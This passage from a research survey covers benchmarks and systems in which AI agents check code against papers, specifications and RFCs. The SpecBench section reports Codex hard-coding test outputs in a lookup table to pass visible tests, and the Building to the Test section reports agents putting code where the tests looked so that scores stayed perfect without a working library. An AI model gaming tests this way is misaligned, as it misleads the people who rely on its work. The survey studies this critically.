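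GPT-5 found 65.7 percent of the planted discrepancies in computer science and 74.7 percent of those in other fields. Length may also explain this difference, because the computer science repositories were larger, with a median of 53,000 tokens against 31,000. The test does not measure how well models find real discrepancies in physics or biology.

Most of the leading models also did worst on papers from 2025, which they were less likely to have seen in training. To test how much the models relied on the paper in the prompt, Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed it and gave them only the code. The eight best models' average recall on real discrepancies fell from 39.9 to 20.8 percent. The models could have found the discrepancies they still caught by using summaries in the repository or remembering the paper.

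### What the planted discrepancies measure

Across the 22 models, those that found more of the planted discrepancies also tended to find more of the real ones (correlation 0.94). But the eight best models found an average of 52.5 percent of the planted discrepancies and only 39.9 percent of the real ones. A team that tested an agent only on planted defects would probably overestimate how many real ones it would find.

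A model may be better at finding discrepancies that it planted itself. GPT-5's recall was 29 points higher on planted discrepancies than on real ones. The difference was 18 points for GPT-5 Mini and 21 for GPT-5 Codex, which belong to the same family, and between 5 and 10 for the other three models in the table.

Without the paper in the prompt, the models kept more than two-thirds of their average recall on planted discrepancies (36.3 percent, down from 52.5) and about half on real ones. GPT-5 was told to avoid planting changes that were recognisable from the code alone, but it evidently did not always succeed. A changed line may clash with a variable name, a comment or the way the rest of the file works, much like the leftover import that helped Amazon Q in Zietsman's experiment. Some models may also have remembered the original code. In either case, the score partly measures something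 other than comparing code with its specification, and a second run without the specification shows roughly how much.

### False alarms on papers and code

To estimate precision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined 224 model reports that matched nothing in the answer key, covering 20 papers in their own areas of expertise. Of these reports, 94 percent were correct for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86 percent for GPT-5 and 67 percent for GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-5's mistakes came mainly from ambiguous papers, misreadings and wrong assumptions about outside libraries, while GPT-OSS often misunderstood the code.

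After the researchers added the important new discrepancies to the answer key, it listed 129 across the 20 papers, or more than six per paper. In the main test, GPT-5 had reported an average of 4.6 per paper and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.5. Recall was therefore low partly because the models stopped early. This could also explain the poor result of GPT-5 Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for programming, which reported only 2.2 per paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest instead that general reasoning matters more for this task than specialised coding knowledge.

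All 20 papers had at least one real discrepancy, so this check doesn't show how models behave when the code matches the paper. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases, using 96 research reports written by AI agents, each with its repository. Manual checks found that the code departed from the report in 28 of them. The reported percentages imply that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4, flagged 19 of those 28 repositories, but also 47 of the 68 whose code matched the report. An auditing method from earlier research flagged all 28, but also almost all of the others.

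The gap between Codex's result and the much better precision figures above is smaller than it looks, because a single false report is enough to flag a sound repository. If one report in seven is false, as with GPT-5, a model that makes five reports per repository will wrongly flag about half of the sound repositories.

Shen and colleagues' own system, ReAgent, did better. It turns each claim in the report into a structured record of the method, data, settings and results, then looks for the corresponding code. It caught 23 of the 28 faulty repositories but also flagged 16 sound ones. ReAgent also runs the experiments, but this cannot replace reading the code, because in eight of the 33 repositories where the experiments reproduced the reported numbers, the code still differed from the description.

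Neither Shen and colleagues' study nor *ScientistOne* (2026), a similar audit, reports how often AI-written research code contains extraneous implementations, and neither has a separate category for undescribed components. In Shen and colleagues' study, the most common category was code that differed substantially from the described method (ten cases), and four cases were omitted methods. *ScientistOne* sorts 95 mismatches from 25 papers into missing or incomplete components (49), a different kind of algorithm (37) and deceptive dummy code (9).

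### Searching from both sides

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, attribute the poor recall on extraneous implementations to the direction of the search. A single model, they argue, tends to search only from the paper to the code. Their system, Dude, divides the work among several agents and searches in both directions:

1. A "paper claimer" extracts claims that someone could check in the code. If a claim depends on another source, such as "we split the data as in earlier work", the agent looks that source up on the web.
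2. A "code verifier" searches the repository for each claim. It records whether the code matches, partly matches, contradicts or lacks it, and explains why.
3. A "paper negotiator" checks whether the explanation attributes anything to the paper that the paper does not say. If so, it rewrites the claim more precisely, and a "code negotiator" compares it with the code again. They repeat this for up to two rounds.
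4. A "code claimer" goes through the repository and lists notable choices that the earlier claims did not cover.
5. A "paper verifier" discards choices with little bearing on the paper's contribution and looks for the others in the text.
6. An "orchestrator" coordinates the negotiation and sorts the results into the three types, counting partial matches as incorrect implementations.

The third step deals with false alarms that arise when the paper is less specific than the code. If a paper says only that the data is normalised, an agent may assume a particular formula and then report a mismatch when the code uses another, although the paper allows both.

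Liu and colleagues tested Dude on the 92 real discrepancies from SciCoQA. The counts below, for GPT-5.4, follow from their percentages.

| Method | Found, out of 92 | False alarms | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, SciCoQA's instructions | 54 | 5 | 0.71 |
| One agent, told to search in both directions | 59 | 11 | 0.75 |
| Agents that debate their findings | 55 | 4 | 1.28 |
| Several agents searching in both directions, without negotiation or filtering | 69 | 24 | 1.04 |
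| Dude without negotiation | 69 | 10 | not given |
| Dude without filtering | 75 | 26 | not given |
| Dude | 74 | 5 | 0.76 |

The single agent's result of 54 is not directly comparable with Baumgärtner and Gurevych's best result of 43. All the methods could search files and the web, so even the single agent had access to more information than the models in the original test. Liu and colleagues also used a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

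Dude found 20 more discrepancies than the single agent without raising more false alarms. Two ablations each removed one part of the system. Without filtering, Dude found one more discrepancy but raised 21 more false alarms. Without negotiation, it found five fewer discrepancies and raised five more false alarms.

Averaged over four models, Dude's recall on extraneous implementations was 28.5 points higher than the single agent's. Its smallest gain on any type was 19.1 points. The larger gain on extraneous implementations suggests that searching from the code helps. But Dude also improved considerably on missing and incorrect implementations, which a search from the paper should be able to find. Much of its advantage may therefore come from giving each agent less to read and a narrower job. Liu and colleagues did not report results for a version of Dude with only the search from the code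 removed, which would have separated the two effects.

Telling one agent to search in both directions raised the number of discrepancies found from 54 to 59 with GPT-5.4 and from 48 to 59 with DeepSeek V4, but the number stayed at 59 with GPT-5.5. Dude found 76 with GPT-5.5, so the more elaborate system still helped with the newer model.

Dude used 7 percent more tokens than a single agent with GPT-5.4, and 22 percent more with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. Its agents limit token use by exchanging short structured files instead of long conversations and by keeping a record of what they have already searched. The search that starts from the paper, including the web lookups and the negotiation, used almost three-quarters of the tokens.

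Liu and colleagues counted invalid or trivial reports as false alarms but did not score valid reports that were missing from the answer key. Web access could also have affected the results, because an agent might have come across the public GitHub issues and reproducibility papers behind the answer key.

In a second test, which did not use the old answer key, Liu and colleagues ran the methods on 20 recent papers from two leading AI conferences. They checked the reports with Gemini 3.1 Pro and judged unclear cases themselves. Dude made 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones, while the single agent made 29 valid and 3 invalid. Multiple agents without negotiation or filtering made 46 valid reports but 21 invalid ones. Together the methods found 55 different discrepancies, nearly three per paper. This test cannot reveal discrepancies that every method missed.

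Dude's remaining mistakes included treating a demonstration notebook as the official implementation. It also missed a sigmoid, apparently the one described above, that limited values to between 0 and 1 where the paper had set no limits. The paper doesn't mention the sigmoid, so an agent has to work out what the function does to the numbers to find the discrepancy.

### Which mismatches matter

An agent can correctly report that a step described in a paper is missing from the repository, but the researchers may still have performed it. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten bioinformatics projects by hand to find the causes of mismatches between papers and code. In 55 percent of cases, the researchers had apparently considered the code inessential to the release. Some, for example, published a trained model without the scripts that trained it. Another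 27 percent came from mistakes in development or release, such as uploading an old version, and 18 percent from code that ran on a private server or belonged to an outside library.

Extraneous implementations are hard to identify because code contains many choices that a paper has no need to mention. Liu and colleagues give the example of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A paper about making models smaller must describe quantization because it directly affects the reported results. In a paper about a new network design for classification, the same code may be a minor convenience. An agent therefore can't tell from the code alone whether an undocumented choice is a discrepancy.

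This is why Dude filters choices twice. The code claimer first uses a list of the kinds of choice that often matter, such as extra terms in the training loss or special cases that change how a result is scored. The paper verifier then judges each remaining choice against the paper's contribution.

Relevance to the paper's subject is an imperfect test, however, because a choice that looks like routine engineering can change the results. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild an earlier experiment on language models from its written description alone. The description omitted three details: the prompt for the model that judged the answers, that model's output length limit, and how to handle blank answers. Each shifted a reported rate by tens of percentage points. A filter based on relevance could easily discard these details. The surest way to learn whether they matter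 is to change them and rerun the experiment.

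## Violations that a project's own tests do not catch

A project's test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It covers only the cases that somebody thought of, so code can pass every test and still violate its specification. Coding agents also tend to keep changing their code until the tests pass, so a perfect score may show little about behavior the tests don't check.

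### Perfect scores from incomplete programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far test results can overstate what an agent has built. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference implementation) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests separately covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification required these combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets of tests.

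The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones, and the gap was wider for larger programs. In the worst runs (the 90th percentile), rather than typical ones, it grew by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 28. Code size predicts the gap only roughly, since some small tasks produced large gaps and some large tasks produced small ones. The widest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

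One of the widest gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting program recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure that chose between the versions kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

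Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, a term for raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The term fits the lookup table, but they found few deliberate tricks like it. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test and 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. An honest but limited programmer might make the same mistake. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on a database task from 35 to 9 points but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. The gap is therefore better read as measuring how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality, whatever the cause.

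A test suite can also leave out an entire part of the specification. Zhao and colleagues ran their hidden tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed all of its developers' tests, a suite of more than 900 C programs that people use to test commercial compilers, but it passed only 83.3 percent of the hidden tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a C compiler must reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The developers' suite contained only valid programs, so nothing had prompted Claude to write the missing checks.

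Some requirements are hard to test by running the program. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two agents to rebuild a table component for web pages as a reusable library that other developers could use in their own pages. A set of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour on a demonstration page. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real libraries and passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the 11 runs where an agent used the tests, it passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the agent had put some of the working code in the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or did not exist. Replacing the unused library code with code that did nothing left the scores unchanged. One run passed 221 tests without producing a library at all.

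The problem also affects small repairs to established projects. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used formal verification, which proves that code meets a mathematically precise specification on every input the specification allows. About a quarter of the repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test broke the formal specification on some input. AI agents wrote these specifications from informal bug reports, the tests and the correct repair. The specifications went through many checks, but some of these violations may still reflect disagreement over what a vague report required.

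### Selecting violations that the tests miss

An agent could write better checks from the specification to catch violations that the existing tests miss. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this, using only violations that each project's own tests had missed.

They started from *FeatureBench* (2026), a collection of tasks in which an agent adds a feature to an open-source Python project. Each task comes with a written description of the feature, code that implements it correctly and tests. Zhong and colleagues took 30 of these features, from 13 repositories, and built their benchmark in five steps:

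1. Claude Opus 5 split each description into single requirements. It had to copy each one from the description, not infer it from the code.
2. For each requirement, Claude wrote a version of the code that violated that requirement and no other. It also wrote a witness, a set of inputs on which the correct and the faulty code behave differently.
3. The researchers ran the faulty version on the project's tests and discarded it if any test failed. They also discarded it if the witness did not reveal a difference from the correct code.
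4. GPT-5.6-sol, a model from a different family, examined the difference three times. The violation stayed only if a majority of the three judgments confirmed that it broke the requirement.
5. The researchers ran the witnesses for neighbouring requirements, meaning those whose code overlaps, to see whether the faulty version had broken them too. GPT-5.6-sol then judged whether every other requirement still held.

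Each surviving violation could also be used to test checks for other requirements. For example, one faulty version of the refund service might ignore the $500 approval rule, and another might fail to send the customer an email. A check for the approval rule should reject the first and accept the second, because the second still asks for approval. Zhong and colleagues call the second version a valid alternative implementation. They kept a requirement only if it had its own violation and at least one valid alternative from a neighbouring requirement, which left 291 tasks.

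Two authors reviewed 50 of the tasks by hand. They agreed with each other on 94.7 percent of their judgments. After they resolved their disagreements, their verdicts matched the automatic procedure's on 98 percent of the tasks.

The violations are often subtle. In seaborn, a library for drawing charts, one requirement specifies where the edges of a histogram's bars should fall. The faulty version keeps the outermost edges and moves the others by 0.1, so a test of the chart's range or its number of bars would pass. A different seaborn method must return a changed copy of a chart without changing the original, but the faulty version changes both. In MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, a function should use default settings only when the caller supplies none, but the faulty version always uses the defaults.

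### Detection and faithfulness

For each task, an agent received one requirement, the repository and a reference implementation. It had to write scenarios, which are inputs for the code, and checks, which run the code on a scenario and test whether the result meets the requirement. The checks had to work on any suitable scenario, including ones the agent had not written. The instructions told the agent to treat the requirement as the standard and did not say whether the reference implementation met it.

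Zhong and colleagues then ran each agent's checks on the correct code, the violation and the valid alternatives, and computed three rates:

- The detection rate is the share of tasks in which the checks reject the violation.
- The false alarm rate is the share in which they reject the correct code or a valid alternative.
- The faithfulness rate is the share in which they reject the violation and accept everything else.

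One task comes from astropy, an astronomy library. A function that sets the default cosmological model must raise a TypeError if its input is anything other than None, a string or a cosmology object. The faulty version also accepts numbers, but the project's tests pass because none of them calls the function with a number.

A check detects this violation if it passes in the number 3 and fails unless the code raises a TypeError. If it also tests that the string "planck18" returns a certain cosmology object, it still detects the violation, but it now tests more than the requirement, which covers only the error. If a valid alternative raises the error for numbers but handles strings wrongly, the check rejects it, and the task counts as detected but unfaithful.

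The checks that Codex, using GPT-5.6-sol, submitted for this task avoided the problem. They ran the function on strings, cosmology objects and invalid inputs, but asserted a result only where the requirement specified one.

### Results for four agents

In the main experiment, the reference implementation was always the correct code. The second-to-last column gives edge coverage, the share of possible steps between pieces of the relevant code that the agent's scenarios exercised.

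| Agent | Faithfulness (%) | Detection (%) | False alarms (%) | Edge coverage (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode (GLM-5.3) | 62.9 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 84.3 | $1.48 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6-sol) | 61.9 | 81.8 | 23.0 | 82.0 | $0.74 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 50.2 | 65.3 | 20.6 | 72.4 | $1.79 |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 45.0 | 66.7 | 26.8 | 75.1 | $0.43 |

GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate was about eight points higher than GLM-5.3's, but so was the share of tasks on which it raised false alarms. The two were therefore equally faithful within the margin of error. GPT-5.6-sol may also have had a small advantage in detection, since the benchmark contains only violations that the same model had recognised as violations.

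False alarms account for between 42 and 60 percent of each agent's failures. The rest are missed violations, caused by either the scenarios or the checks. To tell which, Zhong and colleagues replaced the agent's scenarios with the witness, whose inputs are known to expose the violation, and reran the same checks wherever the two were compatible. The checks then caught about two-thirds of the violations GPT-5.6-sol had missed and half of those GLM-5.3 had missed. Roughly three-quarters of the misses by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained, so their checks accepted the faulty behaviour even when it occurred. If every incompatible case is blamed on the scenarios, poor scenarios explain at most 33 to 42 percent of failures, depending on the agent.

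A larger step budget helped only some agents. Each agent had 80 steps, or calls to the model, and Zhong and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks with budgets of 30 and 50. With 30 steps, the two open-weight models (DeepSeek and GLM) often ran out before submitting anything, so they submitted checks on only 68 and 77 percent of the tasks. With 50 steps they submitted on 95 percent, but their checks became more faithful only when the budget rose from 50 to 80. The faithfulness of the checks from GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 hardly changed with the budget.

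### Checks that demand too much

Zhong and colleagues attribute the false alarms to over-assertion, where checks demand more than the requirement does. Their measurement probably overstates the problem for an audit of a whole specification, because a valid alternative satisfies the requirement being checked but violates a neighbouring one. If a check for the approval rule also rejects the version with the missing email, that counts as a false alarm even though the fault is real.

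Most of the false alarms involved code with a fault somewhere else, and the published rates do not show how often the check had found that fault. On the 100 repeated tasks, GPT-5.6-sol raised false alarms on 21 but rejected the correct code on only 4. The figures were 19 and 4 for Claude Opus 5, and 12 and 0 for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected the correct code more often, on 15 of the 23 tasks where it raised false alarms.

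*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of over-assertion, because the alternatives were correct as a whole. Agents wrote tests for 619 reported issues in real projects. Lu and colleagues ran each set of tests on an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches (proposed changes to the code) from other agents. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.6 percent of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2 percent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.9 percent of the incorrect patches and accepted 66.8 percent of the correct ones. Some correct patches were counted as not accepted only because a test run crashed or gave no stable result.

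GPT-5.6-sol had the best result among 12 agent configurations, judging every patch correctly and reproducing the original issue on 9.2 percent of the tasks. This measure is strict, because one wrong verdict among more than a hundred patches fails the whole task. The separate rates for correct and incorrect patches better indicate how useful the tests would be.

In one case, the web server Caddy failed to start when its configuration listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test required an error if the list was empty. This requirement made the test reject a correct patch, although neither the issue nor the project's official tests mentioned an empty list. The test also accepted a patch that the official tests rejected for putting the addresses in the wrong order. The issue did not specify an order, so the official tests were arguably too strict on this point.

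Project tests usually come from the same change as the code they check, so they may require details of that particular solution that the specification doesn't mention. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined two benchmarks that use such tests to grade agents. One task is to fix a crash in Django, a framework for building websites, that occurred when someone entered a very large year in a form. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. A repair that stopped the crash but returned the date as entered would fail.

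Aggarwal and Hu had two models judge whether each task's tests would reject some reasonable solutions. Both models flagged the same 23 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for this problem, and the same 35 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. When a model loosened the tests on the flagged tasks in Verified, 61 percent of 2,186 patches that had failed now passed. Some of those patches may have been wrong, because 29 percent of failing patches also passed when the model was forced to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. The gap between the two rates still suggests that many of the original failures were unjustified. An auditor who sees a project test fail should look for the requirement behind it before reporting a violation.

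### When the code shown to the agent is wrong

In Zhong and colleagues' main experiment, the agents saw correct code and wrote checks to catch a violation they had not seen. An auditor has to examine code that may be faulty, so the researchers repeated the 100 tasks with the violating code as the reference implementation. As before, the agents were instructed to follow the requirement and did not know whether the code met it.

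The table gives the percentages for when the agent saw the correct code, then for when it saw the violation. "Rejected correct code" is the part of the false alarm rate that concerns the correct code itself.

| Agent | Detection | False alarms | Rejected correct code | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6-sol) | 83 → 78 | 21 → 37 | 4 → 29 | 65 → 46 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 66 → 33 | 19 → 38 | 4 → 31 | 52 → 21 |
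| OpenCode (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 70 → 67 | 23 → 48 | 15 → 41 | 52 → 28 |
| OpenCode (GLM-5.3) | 75 → 44 | 12 → 24 | 0 → 12 | 68 → 39 |

Every agent's faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points. Having the faulty code did not help any agent detect the violation, even though the agents could now run the code and compare its behaviour with the requirement. The objection about neighbouring faults does not apply to the large rise in the third column, because the correct code has none of the planted faults.

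When an agent's own checks rejected the code it had been shown, either the code violated the requirement or the check was wrong. Each agent nearly always chose the same explanation, but the agents differed in which one they chose.

Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 concluded that the check was wrong. Their final checks often accepted the faulty code, and their detection rates fell by 33 and 31 points. Claude's final checks sometimes accepted the violation and rejected the correct code. Claude Opus 5 had also written the violations, but this evidently did not help it detect them.

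GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro concluded that the code was at fault. Their detection rates fell by only 5 and 3 points, but many of the checks behind those rejections were wrong. GPT-5.6-sol's checks rejected the correct code on 29 of the 100 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on 41. A team using either agent would learn about most of the violations, but would also see many checks that still failed after someone fixed the code.

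Neither habit is safe for an audit. When a check fails, the agent needs to reread the requirement and decide whether its wording supports what the check tested for.

An agent that wrote the code faces the same difficulty. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write short programs from descriptions, kept the faulty ones and compared two ways of testing them. Tests that a model wrote before any code existed exposed about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers removed easily exposed faults and kept the hardest one for each task.

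Common ways of judging tests can hide this copying. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a fault copied from the code will pass on that code and run the faulty lines. A team that rates tests by whether they pass and how much code they cover would find no problem with such a test.

### Stopping after the first bug

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also contains planted bugs that a project's own tests miss, but often has several in the same library. It has 100 problems with 365 bugs across 40 Python libraries. An agent reads the library's documentation and writes property-based tests, which check that general rules hold for random inputs. Most of the bugs appear only with unusual inputs or a particular sequence of calls, so ordinary random values seldom reveal them.

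A bug counts as found if at least one test fails while the bug is present and passes once the researchers remove it. This is more lenient than Zhong and colleagues' method, because a test only has to pass on one repaired version. A test that requires some accidental detail of that version still gets full credit. A test that fails both before and after the repair gets no credit but does not lower the agent's score.

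When instructed to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1 and 83.4 percent of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2 percent. These rates are for problems that are harder than a random selection would be, because the researchers dropped or redesigned any problem on which both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 had found every bug in a single trial.

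Opus 4.8's recall depended heavily on its instructions. When it was prompted only to write a test that fails on the current library, its recall fell to 39.3 percent. It found at least one bug in 97 percent of the problems but every bug in only 12 percent, because it usually stopped after the first. A shorter prompt with instructions to use property-based testing and cover the whole specification restored its recall to 80.8 percent. Adding advice on what kinds of property to look for did not improve recall further. The shorter prompt changed both the method and the goal, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but Jing and colleagues think the instruction to cover the whole specification probably accounts for the improvement.

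Two different prompts can also complement each other. With the property-based instructions, Sonnet 4.6 found 86.8 percent of the bugs in at least two of three runs. Including the bugs it found equally reliably with the open-ended prompt raised the total to 95.1 percent. Zietsman's reviewers nearly always gave the same answer when they saw the same function again, so running a second, different prompt may be more useful than repeating the first.

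The two prompts led to different mistakes. In a sample of failures with the open-ended prompt, 59 percent came from tests that expected the wrong result. With the property-based instructions, the usual problem was that the random inputs never reached the bug. Some tests drew values from the wrong range, and others filtered out the inputs that would have triggered it. This differs from SpecGuardBench, where the checks caused more failures than the scenarios, perhaps because Jing and colleagues chose bugs that are hard to trigger.

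### Extra code that breaks no requirement

SpecGuardBench and PBT-Bench contain only Python code, and neither reports separate results for missing and incorrect implementations. Zhong and colleagues classify requirements by the kind of check they need. About half concern what a function returns, and another 18 percent concern how it handles particular inputs, such as invalid ones.

Neither benchmark has a category for extraneous implementations. The closest cases in SpecGuardBench are 14 requirements, about 5 percent of the total, that forbid a side effect, such as the rule that a seaborn method must leave the original chart unchanged. Code that breaks such a rule does something extra, but an agent can find the violation by starting from the specification, because a requirement forbids it. Every task gives the agent a requirement to start from, so even a perfect score on all 291 tasks would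 not show whether the agent could find the refund service's bulk endpoint.

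## Software audited against published standards

Many programs implement a specification that someone else published. For example, the rules for internet traffic come in documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments), which anyone may implement. RFCs suit an audit because they are public and detailed, and mark many requirements with fixed words such as MUST and SHOULD.

The defects in software audited against published standards are accidental, so an agent can't find them by spotting the traces that planting a defect can leave. Researchers can measure precision by checking each defect the agent reports. But because nobody knows how many defects the software contains, they can estimate recall only by comparing the agent's findings with what other people or tools have found.

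### Network protocols and their RFCs

*An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RFCScan, an agent that compares network software with its RFC. Later work cites the agent as RFCAudit. It imitates a human auditor by first learning what each part of the code is for and then checking the RFC section by section.

The first stage builds an index. A model writes a short summary of every function, combines these into a summary of each file, and continues upwards through the directories to the whole repository. In the second stage, the agent takes one section of the RFC at a time and works through a loop:

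1. It starts at the top directory and uses the summaries to choose the relevant directories, files and functions.
2. It reads those functions and decides whether the code conforms, doesn't conform, or needs more context to judge.
3. If it needs more context, it fetches the definition of a data structure, a function that the code calls, or the functions that call it. Then it decides again.
4. If it finds a violation, it reviews its own evidence and reasoning, and either confirms the report or drops it.

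One of the bugs it found was in software for Babel, a protocol that routers use to share routes. When a router loses every usable route to a destination but still has stored routes that it can't currently use, the RFC requires it to send a request that may bring one of them back. The agent located the function that handles lost routes, fetched two related functions, and found that the code looked only for usable routes and never sent the request, so the router could stay cut off from the destination. The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

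Zheng and colleagues ran RFCAudit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on implementations of six protocols: Babel, BFD, NHRP, RIPng, DHCP and IGMP. The implementations ranged from 5,200 to 17,300 lines of code, and the RFCs from 19 to 54 pages. Each audit took about 81 minutes and cost about $5. Of the agent's 83 reports, 68 were correct (81.9 percent precision). These 68 reports covered 47 distinct bugs, because several reports could concern the same fault.

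By the time of publication, developers had confirmed or accepted a fix for 20 of the 47 bugs. Seven of those 20 were already in the projects' public records when the agent found them. Of the 40 new bugs, developers had confirmed or accepted a fix for 13, and the other 27 were still waiting for a decision. No developer who replied had rejected a report.

The table compares RFCAudit with versions of it that each lack one part, and with GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant that received the same RFC sections one at a time.

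| Method | Precision (%) | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|
| RFCAudit | 81.9 | 47 |
| RFCAudit without code summaries | 51.4 | 26 |
| RFCAudit without fetching more code | 44.7 | 35 |
| RFCAudit without the final review | 35.7 | 44 |
| Copilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3 | 37 |
| Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.9 | 26 |
| Copilot with GPT-4o | 11.4 | 16 |

The bug counts for the last two rows are minimums, because those models made 538 and 1,315 reports and the researchers checked only a sample of 166 from each. Precision is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that much of the difficulty is in giving the model the right code. Without summaries to guide it, the agent found barely half as many bugs, and half of its reports were wrong.

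The final review removed most of the false alarms, but it may have discarded real bugs too. In the Babel code, the system found 13 bugs without the review and 10 with it. The study doesn't report recall, but these counts imply that the full system's recall for Babel was at most 10 out of 13.

RFCAudit found 47 bugs, and the bug list describes 24 of them as a missing step, usually a check on incoming data. Others were incorrect implementations, such as a delay of half a second where the RFC requires ten seconds.

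One bug did involve extra code. BFD, a protocol for detecting broken connections, requires routers to identify a session only by a number in the message. The software also compared the sender's address, so it could reject valid messages after an address changed. The developers accepted a patch that removed the comparison. The agent could find this bug because the RFC rules out using anything else to identify a session. It would have had no reason to notice an extra feature that the RFC doesn't cover.

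### Ethereum clients in a live contest

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Several teams have written programs for it, called clients, in different programming languages but from one shared specification. If one client departs from the specification, computers running it may hold a different version of the ledger from the rest, which can split the network.

In September and October 2025, the Ethereum Foundation held a four-week contest to find defects in the code for an upgrade called Fusaka. Sherlock, the company that ran it, counted more than 510 participants. They made 366 submissions, and the judges accepted 101. Of these, 15 reported defects of Low, Medium or High severity, and the rest were informational.

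In *SPECA*, Kamba and Sannai (2026) describe the system they entered. It extracts each requirement from the specification, guided by words such as MUST and SHOULD, and gives it an identifier so that an auditor can trace any finding back to the text. It then finds the code for each requirement, first by keyword and then with a model's judgment. The resulting checklist has three questions for each requirement: whether any code addresses it, whether that code is correct, and whether the code covers every condition and edge case.

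When a check failed in one client, SPECA looked for the same fault in the others. Auditors often compare clients by giving them the same input and looking for different behaviour, but this misses mistakes that arise when every team misreads the specification in the same way. A checklist based on the specification can still catch them.

Kamba and Sannai made 54 submissions, and the judges accepted 17. Thirteen of those came from carrying a check over from one client to another. One idea can count several times, so the number of separate insights may be fewer than 13. For example, a missing upper limit in one client led to three more findings elsewhere.

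Of the 17, one was a Low defect and none was High or Medium. Kamba and Sannai missed seven High and Medium defects. They attribute four of them to details or unstated assumptions in the specification, two to timing, and one to an external library.

Few of the 37 rejected submissions had misread the code. The causes were:

- wrong assumptions about which parts of the system are trustworthy or in scope (21)
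- problems that someone had already reported (8)
- errors in the analysis (5)
- faults outside the Fusaka upgrade (3)

An Ethereum computer runs two programs, a consensus client that agrees on blocks with other computers and an execution client that processes transactions. The largest group of mistaken reports was about consensus clients that lacked defenses against data from the execution client. SPECA made these reports because its instructions treated that data as untrustworthy, but the contest rules required trusting it. The agent could describe the code correctly and still be wrong that it should do more, much like the agents in SpecGuardBench whose checks were stricter than the requirement.

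### One set of properties for ten programs

Two months later, Kamba, Murakami and Sannai (2026), in *Beyond Code Reasoning*, published a redesigned SPECA. It turns the specification into explicit security properties, each a single statement that should be true of the code. There are four types:

- An invariant must hold at all times. For example, a computer on the network always keeps a minimum number of data columns.
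- A precondition must hold before an operation. Before the code verifies a batch of data, the number of inputs must match the number of commitments (short cryptographic values that stand for the data).
- A postcondition must hold after an operation. After a computer changes which data it stores, the new set must cover all the required parts of the network.
- A trust assumption is something a component relies on but doesn't enforce, such as the execution client returning valid block data.

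The refund service's $500 rule would be a precondition, because a manager must have approved the refund before the service pays it.

SPECA works in six phases. The first three run once for a specification, and the last three run separately on each program:

1. A model collects the specification documents and indexes them.
2. It breaks each document into graphs of the steps described, noting what must stay true at each step.
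3. It writes properties from these graphs, from standard lists of security threats and weaknesses, and from the rules on what the audit covers.
4. A code-analysis tool links each property to the functions that should enforce it.
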